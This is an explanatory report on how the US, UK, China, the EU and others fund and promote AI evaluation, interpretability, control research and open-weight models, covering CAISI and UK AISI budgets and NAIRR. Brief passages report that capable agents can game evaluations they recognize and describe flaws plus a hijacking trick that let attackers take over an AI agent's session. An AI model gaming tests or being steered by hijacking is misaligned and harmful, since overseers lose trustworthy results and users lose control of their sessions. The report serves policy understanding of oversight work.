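# Government funding and promotion of AI evaluation, interpretability and open-weight models

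## What does it mean for a government to fund or promote these three things?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models, called frontier models. Since 2023, governments have tried to get more of three things than those companies supply by themselves: tests of what the models can do, research into how models work and how people can control them, and models that anyone may download and run.

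A government funds work in these areas by paying salaries, grants or computing bills, which usually requires a legislature's consent. It can promote that work just by changing a purchasing rule, exempting a product from a regulation, or announcing that it wants more of it.

### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026, for instance, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, estimated that the leading downloadable models trailed the best private ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

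Tests like this observe a model from outside, which becomes a weakness once the model can tell it is being tested. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, says in its research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), that capable agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, can game an evaluation when they recognize it.

*Interpretability* is research that makes a model's behaviour, and the internal processes behind it, understandable to people. If a model labels a satellite photograph as a missile site, a researcher might look for the internal pattern that produced the label, switch it off, and see whether the answer changes. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* likens the field to an MRI scan of the model. DARPA uses a broader definition that includes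 methods that never look inside the model, so more projects can qualify for its funding.

*AI control* is research on keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set, even if nobody can fully trust the systems. For example, an agent might be allowed to act freely on an isolated test machine but need a person's approval before acting on a live one. Checking every action would slow the agent too much, so DARPA wants researchers to study arrangements in which only high-stakes actions need approval. DARPA groups both fields with *adversarial robustness*, a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack.

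A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. The developer of a *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. The developer of an *open-weight model*, such as the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, publishes the weights, so anyone can download, modify and run the model. This also means that users can often remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

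An *open-source model* comes with its training code and information about its data as well as its weights. Many writers use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably, as CNN does in its August 2026 explainer *Open vs. closed*. The explainer also confusingly compares an open-weight model to a blueprint. The weights are closer to the finished product, and the training code and data information are the blueprint.

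### A short chronology

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 (Expansión, *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno*, 2026), and the United Kingdom founded its own AI Safety Institute that year. Both institutes dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced the American change to its staff and advisers (NIST, 2025). On 23 July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan, the current US national AI strategy.

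There were three main events in 2026. In June, DARPA launched AI Forge, a programme of university research on interpretability, control and robustness. In September, an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's confused reception. The third event was an autumn accord on voluntary standards and independent auditors, covered in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

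### The instruments

A government's most direct option is to run a laboratory, such as CAISI, with its own staff. NIST sets out the centre's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name the centre took in autumn 2026. These duties include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessments of foreign models such as the Chinese GLM-5.2.

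With a research grant, a government pays outsiders in advance for work they have proposed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university research in computer science, put $75 million into a project to build fully open AI models for scientists. The chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million, according to NSF, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI leads the work. A government can instead offer a prize for a specific result and pay only whoever achieves it.

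An advance market commitment applies the same idea to a whole product. Hedlin wants the US government to set performance and safety criteria for open-weight frontier models and promise payment to American developers who meet them. He thinks this would require tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, the White House requested less than $30 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027.

Governments can also provide computing time, which academic researchers often cannot afford. In the United States, NSF gives researchers access to computing power, data and models through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). More than 25 private-sector partners take part, so the government does not pay the whole cost. Tax credits, which the Federation of American Scientists also recommends, require no direct spending but reduce tax revenue.

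Procurement is even cheaper, at least in theory. Agencies already buy AI systems, so favoring one kind means accepting only a difference in price or quality. The Federation suggests that buyers count ignorance of a model's inner workings against it when they compare bids. It concedes that this would require some ranking of how interpretable different systems are, which is difficult to produce at present. Hedlin would have the agencies that gain most from running and customizing their own models give preference to American open-weight ones.

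Governments spend almost nothing when they exempt developers from rules or simply encourage them. In August 2026 the White House introduced a framework for reviewing advanced models before release and left open models out of it, according to CNN's unnamed sources. The review was voluntary, so open developers were exempted from a request rather than a legal duty. Any harm from the exemption falls on whoever would have benefited from the review. Encouragement is the weakest instrument, and officials can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. It can still matter for open-weight models, because companies already have the weights and need only decide to publish them, but encouragement alone won't produce a testing laboratory.

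### From a promise to a published result

The Federation of American Scientists describes how the US government should turn a promise into funding. The White House's science and technology council names a subject as a strategic priority. The Office of Management and Budget then tells agencies to plan for it and they include the work in their budget requests. Congress reviews the requests and provides money, which the agencies award. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has been through most of these stages, though not in that order.

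A federal task force recommended a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2023. An executive order from President Biden set up the pilot, which opened in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Trump's AI Action Plan then proposed to widen access to computing through NAIRR. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the plan's key proposals are only proposals. Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of the plan immediately, covering data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. None of the three covered NAIRR, and many promises in government strategies likewise remain proposals.

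The *budget request* is what the president asks Congress for. NSF drafted its request for fiscal year 2026 before the Action Plan was finished. In that document, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the agency promised to keep supporting the NAIRR pilot and asked for $655 million for AI as a whole, but gave no separate figure for NAIRR. Without one, the commitment is hard to trace, and managers can shrink it without telling anyone.

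*Authorization* is a law that permits a programme and sets how much the government may spend on it. The CREATE AI Act would authorize NAIRR. Senators from both parties reintroduced it in spring 2026 after earlier attempts had failed, and the House Science Committee took up the House version in June. At the same session, the committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by 17 September, no bill from the bipartisan AI package that cleared the committee that summer had reached the House floor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind much of the package, called it "a frustratingly slow process."

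NAIRR and CAISI both operated without these laws, so a programme can sometimes run without an authorization, but the next administration can close it more easily. An authorization also does not guarantee any money, which requires a separate law, the *appropriation*. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, shows how much the authorized, requested and appropriated amounts can differ for NSF. Congress had authorized $18.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, and the White House requested $4.0 billion. The most recent appropriation, for 2026, was $8.75 billion.

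After an agency receives money, it still has to get it to someone who can use it. NSF published its call for an organization to run NAIRR permanently, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), on 2 September 2025, with full proposals due the following February. The award came almost exactly a year after the call. Bruch (2026), writing for the winner, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports that it is worth $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to set up and run an operations centre. By then, the NAIRR pilot had passed its planned end date of January 2026.

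Most applicants for public research money get nothing. NSF expected to fund 7% of competitive proposals under the 2027 budget request, down from 18%. In 2021 its director told Congress that the agency could afford only half of what it might have funded. Starting in April 2025, NSF also terminated many grants it had already made, including some on deepfake detection and other AI topics, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026).

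The published result comes last. NSF credits the NAIRR pilot with supporting over 800 research projects, a respectable number for two and a half years. But that number only measures how many projects received help, not what they found or how many would have gone ahead on other computers.

### The economic reasoning

The usual argument for public support is that this work is a *public good*, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it, so markets tend to supply too little of it. A published evaluation helps every customer choosing between models, including those who contributed nothing to the test. A published interpretability method is as useful to the inventor's competitors as to the inventor. Developers of open-weight models give away the product itself, and Hedlin notes that some of these companies report trouble raising capital for that reason.

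Suppose a new testing method costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to the company developing it and $30 million to the country as a whole. The company will not develop it, although doing so would leave the country $20 million better off. A grant of slightly more than $6 million would make development worthwhile for the company. If the method were instead worth $12 million to the company, the company would develop it anyway, and the same grant would only cover part of its costs.

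Economists call the second outcome crowding out. Whether it happens depends on what companies would do without the grant, and people who make the public-good argument often understate how much that is. Frontier companies do pay for interpretability research. The Federation of American Scientists cites several of their results, and Anthropic's chief executive has called the work urgent. They also test their own models, since they lose customers when a model misbehaves. It is more defensible to say that companies do less of this work than the public would want, or aim it at different problems. DARPA makes a similar argument. It says private industry neglects the military's questions because they lack an immediate commercial payoff, and that its programme will complement commercial research and draw companies into it. That may well be right, but DARPA is funding the programme and is describing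 what it intends to happen.

Joint funding is also ambiguous. When Nvidia put in $77 million alongside NSF's $75 million, the public money may have attracted the private money, or Nvidia, which benefits when more people run AI models on its chips, may have gotten taxpayers to cover about half of something it wanted.

Public money that replaces private money can still make a difference if it changes who does the research and who sees the results. Senator Cory Booker, a sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, defends NAIRR partly by arguing that a few large companies should not shape AI research alone. AI Forge expects its university teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. A company paying for the same research could keep it private.

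The benefits of a public good reach people who did not pay for it, including foreign competitors, so a government that funds open models is also subsidizing those competitors with its own taxpayers' money. Harm can also reach people who had no part in the release. If someone strips the safeguards from a published model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers harm that neither the developer nor the government that encouraged the release had to take into account.

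## What have national AI strategies promised?

Governments usually justify their AI strategies as ways to win a race, defend the country or depend less on foreigners, and seldom use the economic argument about public goods. The reason a government gives tends to determine which agency gets the work and what that agency buys.

A promise in a national AI strategy is harder to abandon when it specifies the responsible body, its budget, a deadline and a result that outsiders can check. The US AI Action Plan does poorly by this standard, since it usually names an agency but almost never gives a budget, deadline or checkable result. The British, Chinese and European plans contain more figures, but most of them concern computing power or the spread of AI through the economy, and few concern evaluation or interpretability.

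### The US AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the plan with David Sacks, the AI and cryptocurrency adviser, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser.

The 2025 US AI Action Plan has 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The sections on open models, on interpretability, control and robustness, and on evaluations contain 13 of them, all tasks for the federal government. The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to government rather than companies.

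The White House wants open models because startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, and businesses and agencies can use them with sensitive data without sending that data to anyone. It adds that academic researchers often need the weights to do rigorous experiments. It also sees "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become the standard in some industries and in research worldwide. Still, it lets developers decide whether to release a model and limits the government to creating a "supportive environment".

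The most detailed of the five actions on open models concerns the market for computing power. A company that needs a lot of it must often sign a long contract with a large cloud provider, and most academics and many startups cannot afford such contracts. The White House wants NIST, NSF and its own Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to work with industry on spot and forward markets like those for commodities. A university laboratory could then rent chips for three weeks at today's price, or agree now on the price of renting them next spring.

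Two more actions would bring more computing, models and data from technology companies into NAIRR, the shared computing resource for researchers, and lay the foundations for running it permanently. Neither has a lead agency, although NSF was already running the pilot. OSTP also has to publish a new national plan for AI research. The last action is for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

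Only NTIA's task is specifically about open models. Cheaper computing helps startups that keep their weights private as much as those that publish them. None of the five actions funds the training or release of an open model. NSF's $75 million for fully open scientific models does not correspond to any of them, so agencies can evidently do more than a strategy calls for, as well as less.

The section on interpretability, control and robustness has a narrower rationale. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The White House therefore wants DARPA to lead a technology programme with CAISI and NSF, the commitment behind AI Forge. It also wants the forthcoming research plan to prioritise these subjects. The remaining action is a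 hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. Five federal bodies share responsibility for the hackathon, with no designated lead.

The military rationale helps explain why the money goes through a defence agency. If the White House had worried mainly about patients or loan applicants who cannot find out why a model turned them down, NSF or a health agency would have been a more natural choice to lead the work, and the researchers would probably be studying different systems.

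For evaluations, the stated concern is whether AI performs reliably in regulated industries. The five actions are:

- NIST, including CAISI, should publish guidelines that help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law.
- NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies should support the science of measuring and evaluating models.
- CAISI should host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare what they have learned.
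- The Department of Energy and NSF should invest in testbeds, which are secure real-world settings for trying out AI systems in fields such as farming, transport and health care.
- The Commerce Department should convene NIST's consortium of outside organizations to develop new measurement techniques.

The White House is more cautious about how evaluation results should be used, asking only that regulators "explore" over time the use of evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

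In its section on free speech, the plan also calls for CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". A separate section on national security calls for CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. One small centre therefore has to serve industrial reliability, ideological competition and defence, and the plan does not rank these purposes.

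Ten of the thirteen actions name at least one agency. None specifies a funding amount or a deadline, and the only number given is the frequency of the meeting, twice a year. A few have results that anyone could verify, such as published guidelines, but an agency could complete those actions with a poor document.

The missing sums are reasonable because Congress controls appropriations and the White House presents the plan as a set of policy recommendations. The missing deadlines are harder to excuse, because the White House does set deadlines for agencies. In a July 2026 memorandum on research budgets, for example, it gave every agency with at least $3 billion a year for research 90 days to submit an action plan for changing how it funds science.

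### The missing research plan

The Action Plan relies on another document, the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, and mentions it in the sections on open models, the science of AI and interpretability. That plan would replace OSTP's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), from the Biden administration.

Work on replacing the 2023 plan began before the Action Plan came out. On 29 April 2025 NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked the public how to rewrite it. The consultation closed a month later with 332 relevant responses, according to NITRD's *90 FR 17835* (2025). The new plan was meant to guide federal research for the following three to five years.

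The plan does not seem to have been published. In June 2026 the 2023 update was still the newest such plan on NITRD's list of AI publications, and OSTP's White House announcements from late May to the end of October 2026 include no AI research plan. The promise to prioritize interpretability in the "forthcoming" plan therefore appears unfulfilled some eighteen months after the consultation closed, and part of the period the plan was meant to cover has passed.

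Agencies have taken their direction from annual memorandums on research priorities, which are less ambitious than the national strategies but may matter more, because agencies read them while drafting their budget requests. In the September 2025 memorandum, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) told agencies to emphasize "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", along with adversarial robustness. They listed better methods of AI evaluation as another priority. The memorandum turned much of the Action Plan's language into budget guidance within two months of the plan's release.

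The next year's guidance, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), dropped this priority. It does not list interpretability, AI control, adversarial robustness, AI evaluation or open-weight models among its priorities for fiscal year 2028. Its main AI priority is the Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research with AI. Kratsios and Vought want scientific datasets, automated laboratories and models trained for particular sciences. They write that the programme should avoid crowding into areas of AI research that already have plenty of private capital.

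Kratsios and Vought come closer to the public-good argument than anyone else in these documents. They tell agencies to favour work whose benefits are slow to arrive, widely shared and hard for a company to capture. Some interpretability research fits that description well, but an official who wants to fund it in 2028 now has to make the case for it. A year earlier, the official could have just cited the memorandum.

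In the memorandum, Kratsios and Vought do suggest that agencies consider advance market commitments and expand their use of prizes, with at least three private dollars for every federal one. Both methods let the government buy results instead of funding proposals. Hedlin's proposal for open-weight frontier models takes the same approach, but the memorandum does not mention such models or promise money for them.

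### What the 2026 documents leave out

Interpretability appeared again a month later in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the science strategy that Congress requires to accompany each national security strategy. The document's appendix updates the official list of critical and emerging technologies. CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* reports that this revision, the first since 2024, cut the number of categories from 18 to 14.

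AI and autonomy is one of the 14 categories, and its 12 subfields include "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security". Agencies should give the categories a dedicated place in their research and prioritize applying them in national security work. Together, the two 2026 documents suggest that the White House now sees interpretability mainly as a security matter and less as a general research priority. That fits DARPA's role but could weaken civilian research's claim on the budget.

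The US critical technology list does not include open-weight AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software development anywhere in the 24-page document. The omission is striking because the White House had credited open models with geostrategic value a year earlier, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy. The appendix lists technologies, whereas publishing weights is a way of distributing one. The foundation models subfield covers large general-purpose models whether open or closed, and the White House describes the subfields as examples, not a complete inventory. The 2024 list had no entry for open weights either.

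The omission of evaluation is more of a change, because the 2024 list had an entry for AI assurance and assessment techniques and the 2026 list has no equivalent. CAISI does not depend on the list for its existence, but a university group that develops testing methods can no longer cite that entry in a grant application.

More detail may come in the plans that OSTP and the National Security Council are supposed to coordinate for each listed technology. Stan expects the AI plan to settle the status of open weights. The White House set no date for these plans.

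US policy on testing has also moved away from the Action Plan's emphasis on guidelines and meetings. In September 2026 the White House had still not released the text of August's voluntary framework for reviewing models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what companies or the White House were expected to do under it. In July, Whitford and Dress had argued in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (2026) that the White House's handling of security flaws had departed from the plan and unsettled markets.

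Firmer commitments could come from the task force that President Trump announced in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, vice chair Scott Kupor said the task force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself. He raised the possibility, then still under discussion, of independent auditors who would report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance.

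### The United Kingdom, China and the European Union

Britain's main strategy is the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Its purpose is economic growth, and Clifford wanted Britain to build its own AI companies instead of only buying from abroad. His firmest recommendation was to expand the country's public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. On evaluation, he recommended that ministers keep supporting and growing UK AISI and invest in tools for checking AI systems, but he didn't propose a sum for either. Unlike the American plan, the British one has no section on open models.

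Ministers agreed to act on the recommendations. A month later they renamed the institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The British and American governments thus arrived at similar reasons for testing models, although Britain had committed more to a public testing body from the start.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" opinions in August 2025 to spread AI through the whole economy. The best-known targets are for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The opinions are more practical about open-source AI than the American plan. The State Council encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and to recognize them in staff assessments. It also calls for a system for evaluating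 what models can do, mainly to help developers improve them. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, coordinates the work. The opinions give no funding amounts for open-source AI or evaluation.

A month earlier, in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, China had called on other governments to cooperate on cross-border open-source communities, a system for testing AI risks, and more research to make AI understandable and safe. The plan set no budget or deadline for these proposals. They still serve China's national interest, because Chinese companies already publish many of the leading open-weight models and would gain if other countries built on them.

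The European Union cites sovereignty as a reason more openly than the others, and it spends mainly on computers. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, planned to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. Its *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025 added about €1 billion to encourage AI use in industry and the public sector. The Commission also urged public bodies to consider European suppliers, with a focus on open-source AI. Evaluation is a smaller part of these strategies, partly because the EU handles it by law. The AI Act gives the Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models, a firmer basis for evaluation than any of the promises described here.

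The table applies the four marks to the main promises. "None" means that the strategy itself lacks that detail, even if a later budget supplied it.

| Promise | Named body | Sum | Deadline | Measurable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: interpretability, control and robustness programme | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | None | None | A programme exists |
| US: meetings on evaluation | CAISI | None | Recurring | At least two a year |
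| US: adoption of open models by smaller businesses | NTIA | None | None | None |
| US: new AI research plan | OSTP | None | None | A plan exists |
| UK: growth of the testing institute | UK AISI | None | None | None |
| UK: public AI computing | The government | None | 2030 | Twentyfold increase |
| China: open-source AI communities | National Development and Reform Commission | None | None | None |
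| EU: AI gigafactories | European Commission | €20 billion | None | Up to five centres |

The firm commitments in national AI strategies are mostly about computing. Ministers can count chips and data centres, and can hold public openings for the data centres. A target for interpretability is much harder to write, because nobody knows in advance what a breakthrough would look like, and counting published papers would reward the wrong thing. A strategy could still commit a sum of money to interpretability and name a body responsible for it.

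### Smaller commitments with distinctive terms

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. One of its seven parts covers "safe and trusted" AI, including tools for testing and explaining models. That part received about 20 crore rupees, or 0.2% of the total, while computing received over 40%.

South Korea made the most measurable promise on open models. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean foundation models and supported them with public computing and data. Its target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and it planned to eliminate teams in successive rounds. The government's reason was sovereignty, but it also expected the teams to release their models openly so that other Korean companies could use them. The target rises whenever the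 leading models improve, so a team could make rapid progress and still miss it.

As of May 2026, Canada had not yet published the refreshed national strategy it had promised. Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, had been in office for a year, and Global News reported that some industry and research leaders were wondering when his talk would turn into action. Canada had already set up an AI safety institute in 2024 without waiting for the strategy, using 50 million Canadian dollars over five years from a budget.

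## How do governments pay for and run AI evaluations?

About a dozen governments, including Canada's, have created a body to test AI models or to find better ways of testing them. Most of these bodies are small. CAISI, the American one, has operated on about $10 million a year, which leading Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee consider too little. The British body's budget is nearly nine times as large.

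### What an evaluation body needs

Skilled staff are expensive because testers need to understand frontier models about as well as the people who build them, and AI companies pay much better than governments. Kratsios made this point to Congress in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said CAISI would need more money to attract talented people for "tours of duty". The maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale is just below $200,000 a year. UK AISI has advertised for research scientists and engineers at £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low compared with pay at frontier AI companies.

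The cost of computing power depends on the kind of test. Asking a model a multiple-choice question costs a fraction of a cent, but an agent may work on a single task for hours, and testers have to repeat each task because the results vary. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and each model attempts every task ten times at $5 per attempt. Comparing seven models would cost $70,000. If longer tasks raise the cost of each attempt to $100, the same comparison would cost $1.4 million, or about a seventh of CAISI's annual appropriation. Computing costs are likely to grow because agents keep getting better at long tasks.

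Access to closed models depends more on developers' goodwill than on money. Anyone can test a closed model through the developer's service after release, but by then it may be too late to fix a problem. Testers also want a version without safeguards, because they can't tell whether a model could help design a weapon if it refuses to try. Only the developer can supply that version, and in the United States and Britain it does so voluntarily. In an order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

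Testers don't need permission to examine an open-weight model. This is probably one reason CAISI's best-known public reports are about Chinese models, whose developers publish the weights.

Test questions lose their value once they are public, because developers train models on text from the internet and a model may have already seen the questions and answers. Evaluation bodies therefore pay experts to write new questions and keep some of them secret. In biology and weapons, they also keep questions secret because readers can learn a good deal about a dangerous procedure from a detailed test of whether a model can explain it. However, outsiders can't check results from secret questions.

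Some tests require classified knowledge. Only someone who knows how a nuclear weapon works can judge whether a model's advice would help to build one, and that person needs a security clearance, a secure building and a computer cut off from the internet. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reviews of powerful models, argues that private testing organizations lack the clearances and the capacity to replace the government. Clearances also slow hiring and exclude most foreign researchers, a serious handicap because the field has so many of them.

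### CAISI's budget

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement that year. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instruction that "up to" $10 million of this should go to CAISI, so NIST could have given it less. Congress also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, as MeriTalk reported in January, but did not raise CAISI's limit to pay for the work.

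For fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration requested an extra $47.7 million and 44 positions for NIST's work on AI research, testing and standards (NIST, 2024). Not all of that would have gone to the AI Safety Institute, but the institute's funding stayed at $10 million.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI borrowed $10 million, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. The loan brings CAISI's resources for 2026 to about $15 million. The fund's managers have prioritized full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), so the loan may reduce CAISI's later budgets.

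For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked Congress to increase CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The House Science Committee puts the new total at $27 million. The figures seem to differ because NIST credits CAISI with the whole $17.0 million increase in NIST's AI budget, while the committee leaves out about $0.9 million of general adjustments.

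About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of frontier models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request also includes 34 new AI positions. Together, the two amounts come to roughly $470,000 per position, but they also have to cover computing.

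The rest of NIST would shrink. The White House wants to cut funding for its laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or by almost 14%. Work on quantum technology would lose $28 million and work on biotechnology $19 million. The biotechnology cut seems inconsistent with strengthening CAISI, which is supposed to test whether models can help people make biological weapons. The House appropriations bill would give the laboratories slightly less, $725.4 million, but would keep a programme for small manufacturers that the White House wanted to close.

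In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), 26 organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST's AI work but did not propose a figure.

Congress has separately considered CAISI's budget in H.R. 9363, which would put the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. At the committee's June session, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He explained that nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

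Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer a more mundane explanation. A procedural rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by House appropriators, which was $20 million for CAISI. The two accounts are compatible. Party politics was not the obstacle in either case, since the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured a higher figure and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

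The $100 million remains in a wider AI bill that Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would also have CAISI license and oversee the private organizations that audit AI companies. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass his AI legislation, which would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

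Senate appropriators released their own bill on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI. CAISI might still get money, since in 2026 the $10 million appeared in a statement that accompanied the law.

| Measure | Money for CAISI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
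| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Government running on a stopgap law until 11 December |
| Fiscal 2027 budget request | $28.0 million | Congress has not decided |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Cleared committee in June; not yet law |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million a year | Withdrawn; the figure survives in the wider bill |
| Senate appropriations bill | No separate figure in the summary | No committee meeting announced by mid-November |

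None of the proposed increases has therefore reached CAISI. The Senate bill is only a proposal, a point The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) makes about the same committee's defence bill. A stopgap law normally holds programmes near the previous year's funding, and bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Lofgren's support for $100 million suggests that a larger budget could survive the change of majority, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

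### The United Kingdom's institute

UK AISI gives its annual budget as £66 million, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Transformer reports that UK AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times.

The British institute's $88 million is 5.9 times the $15 million that CAISI has with its loan, and 8.8 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Both ratios are roughly right, but the second is the better guide to what each government has committed, since the loan is temporary and may need repaying. If Congress granted the full 2027 request, the British institute would still have about three times as much as CAISI. At $100 million a year, CAISI would overtake it.

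Salaries are also lower in Britain, so the same money pays for more staff. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer puts its total staff at more than three times CAISI's. The institute also has priority access to public computing infrastructure that cost the government more than £1.5 billion, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Its resources are therefore larger than its budget suggests, although it shares those machines with other researchers.

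UK AISI's most widely useful product may be Inspect, a free software framework for building and running evaluations. It was released in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A tester supplies a set of tasks with the correct answers or a marking rule. Inspect gives each task to the model, along with any tools it needs, such as a command line on an isolated computer. It then scores the result and keeps a full record of what the model did. Before Inspect, many groups wrote their own software for this, and small differences in that software could change a model's score. Companies, universities and other governments now use Inspect.

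Britain has no law that makes developers hand over their models. The government has instead signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, some of them before release. Companies sometimes gave it versions with safeguards removed and information about how the safeguards worked. A developer could stop cooperating at any time, though it would have to explain why.

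UK AISI's larger budget seems to help it find more vulnerabilities. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several and CAISI with none, according to Transformer. This is a rough measure, because companies choose which findings to publish. But in 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two flaws in ChatGPT agent. Combined with a trick for hijacking the model, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's computer session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

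### Other governments' testing bodies

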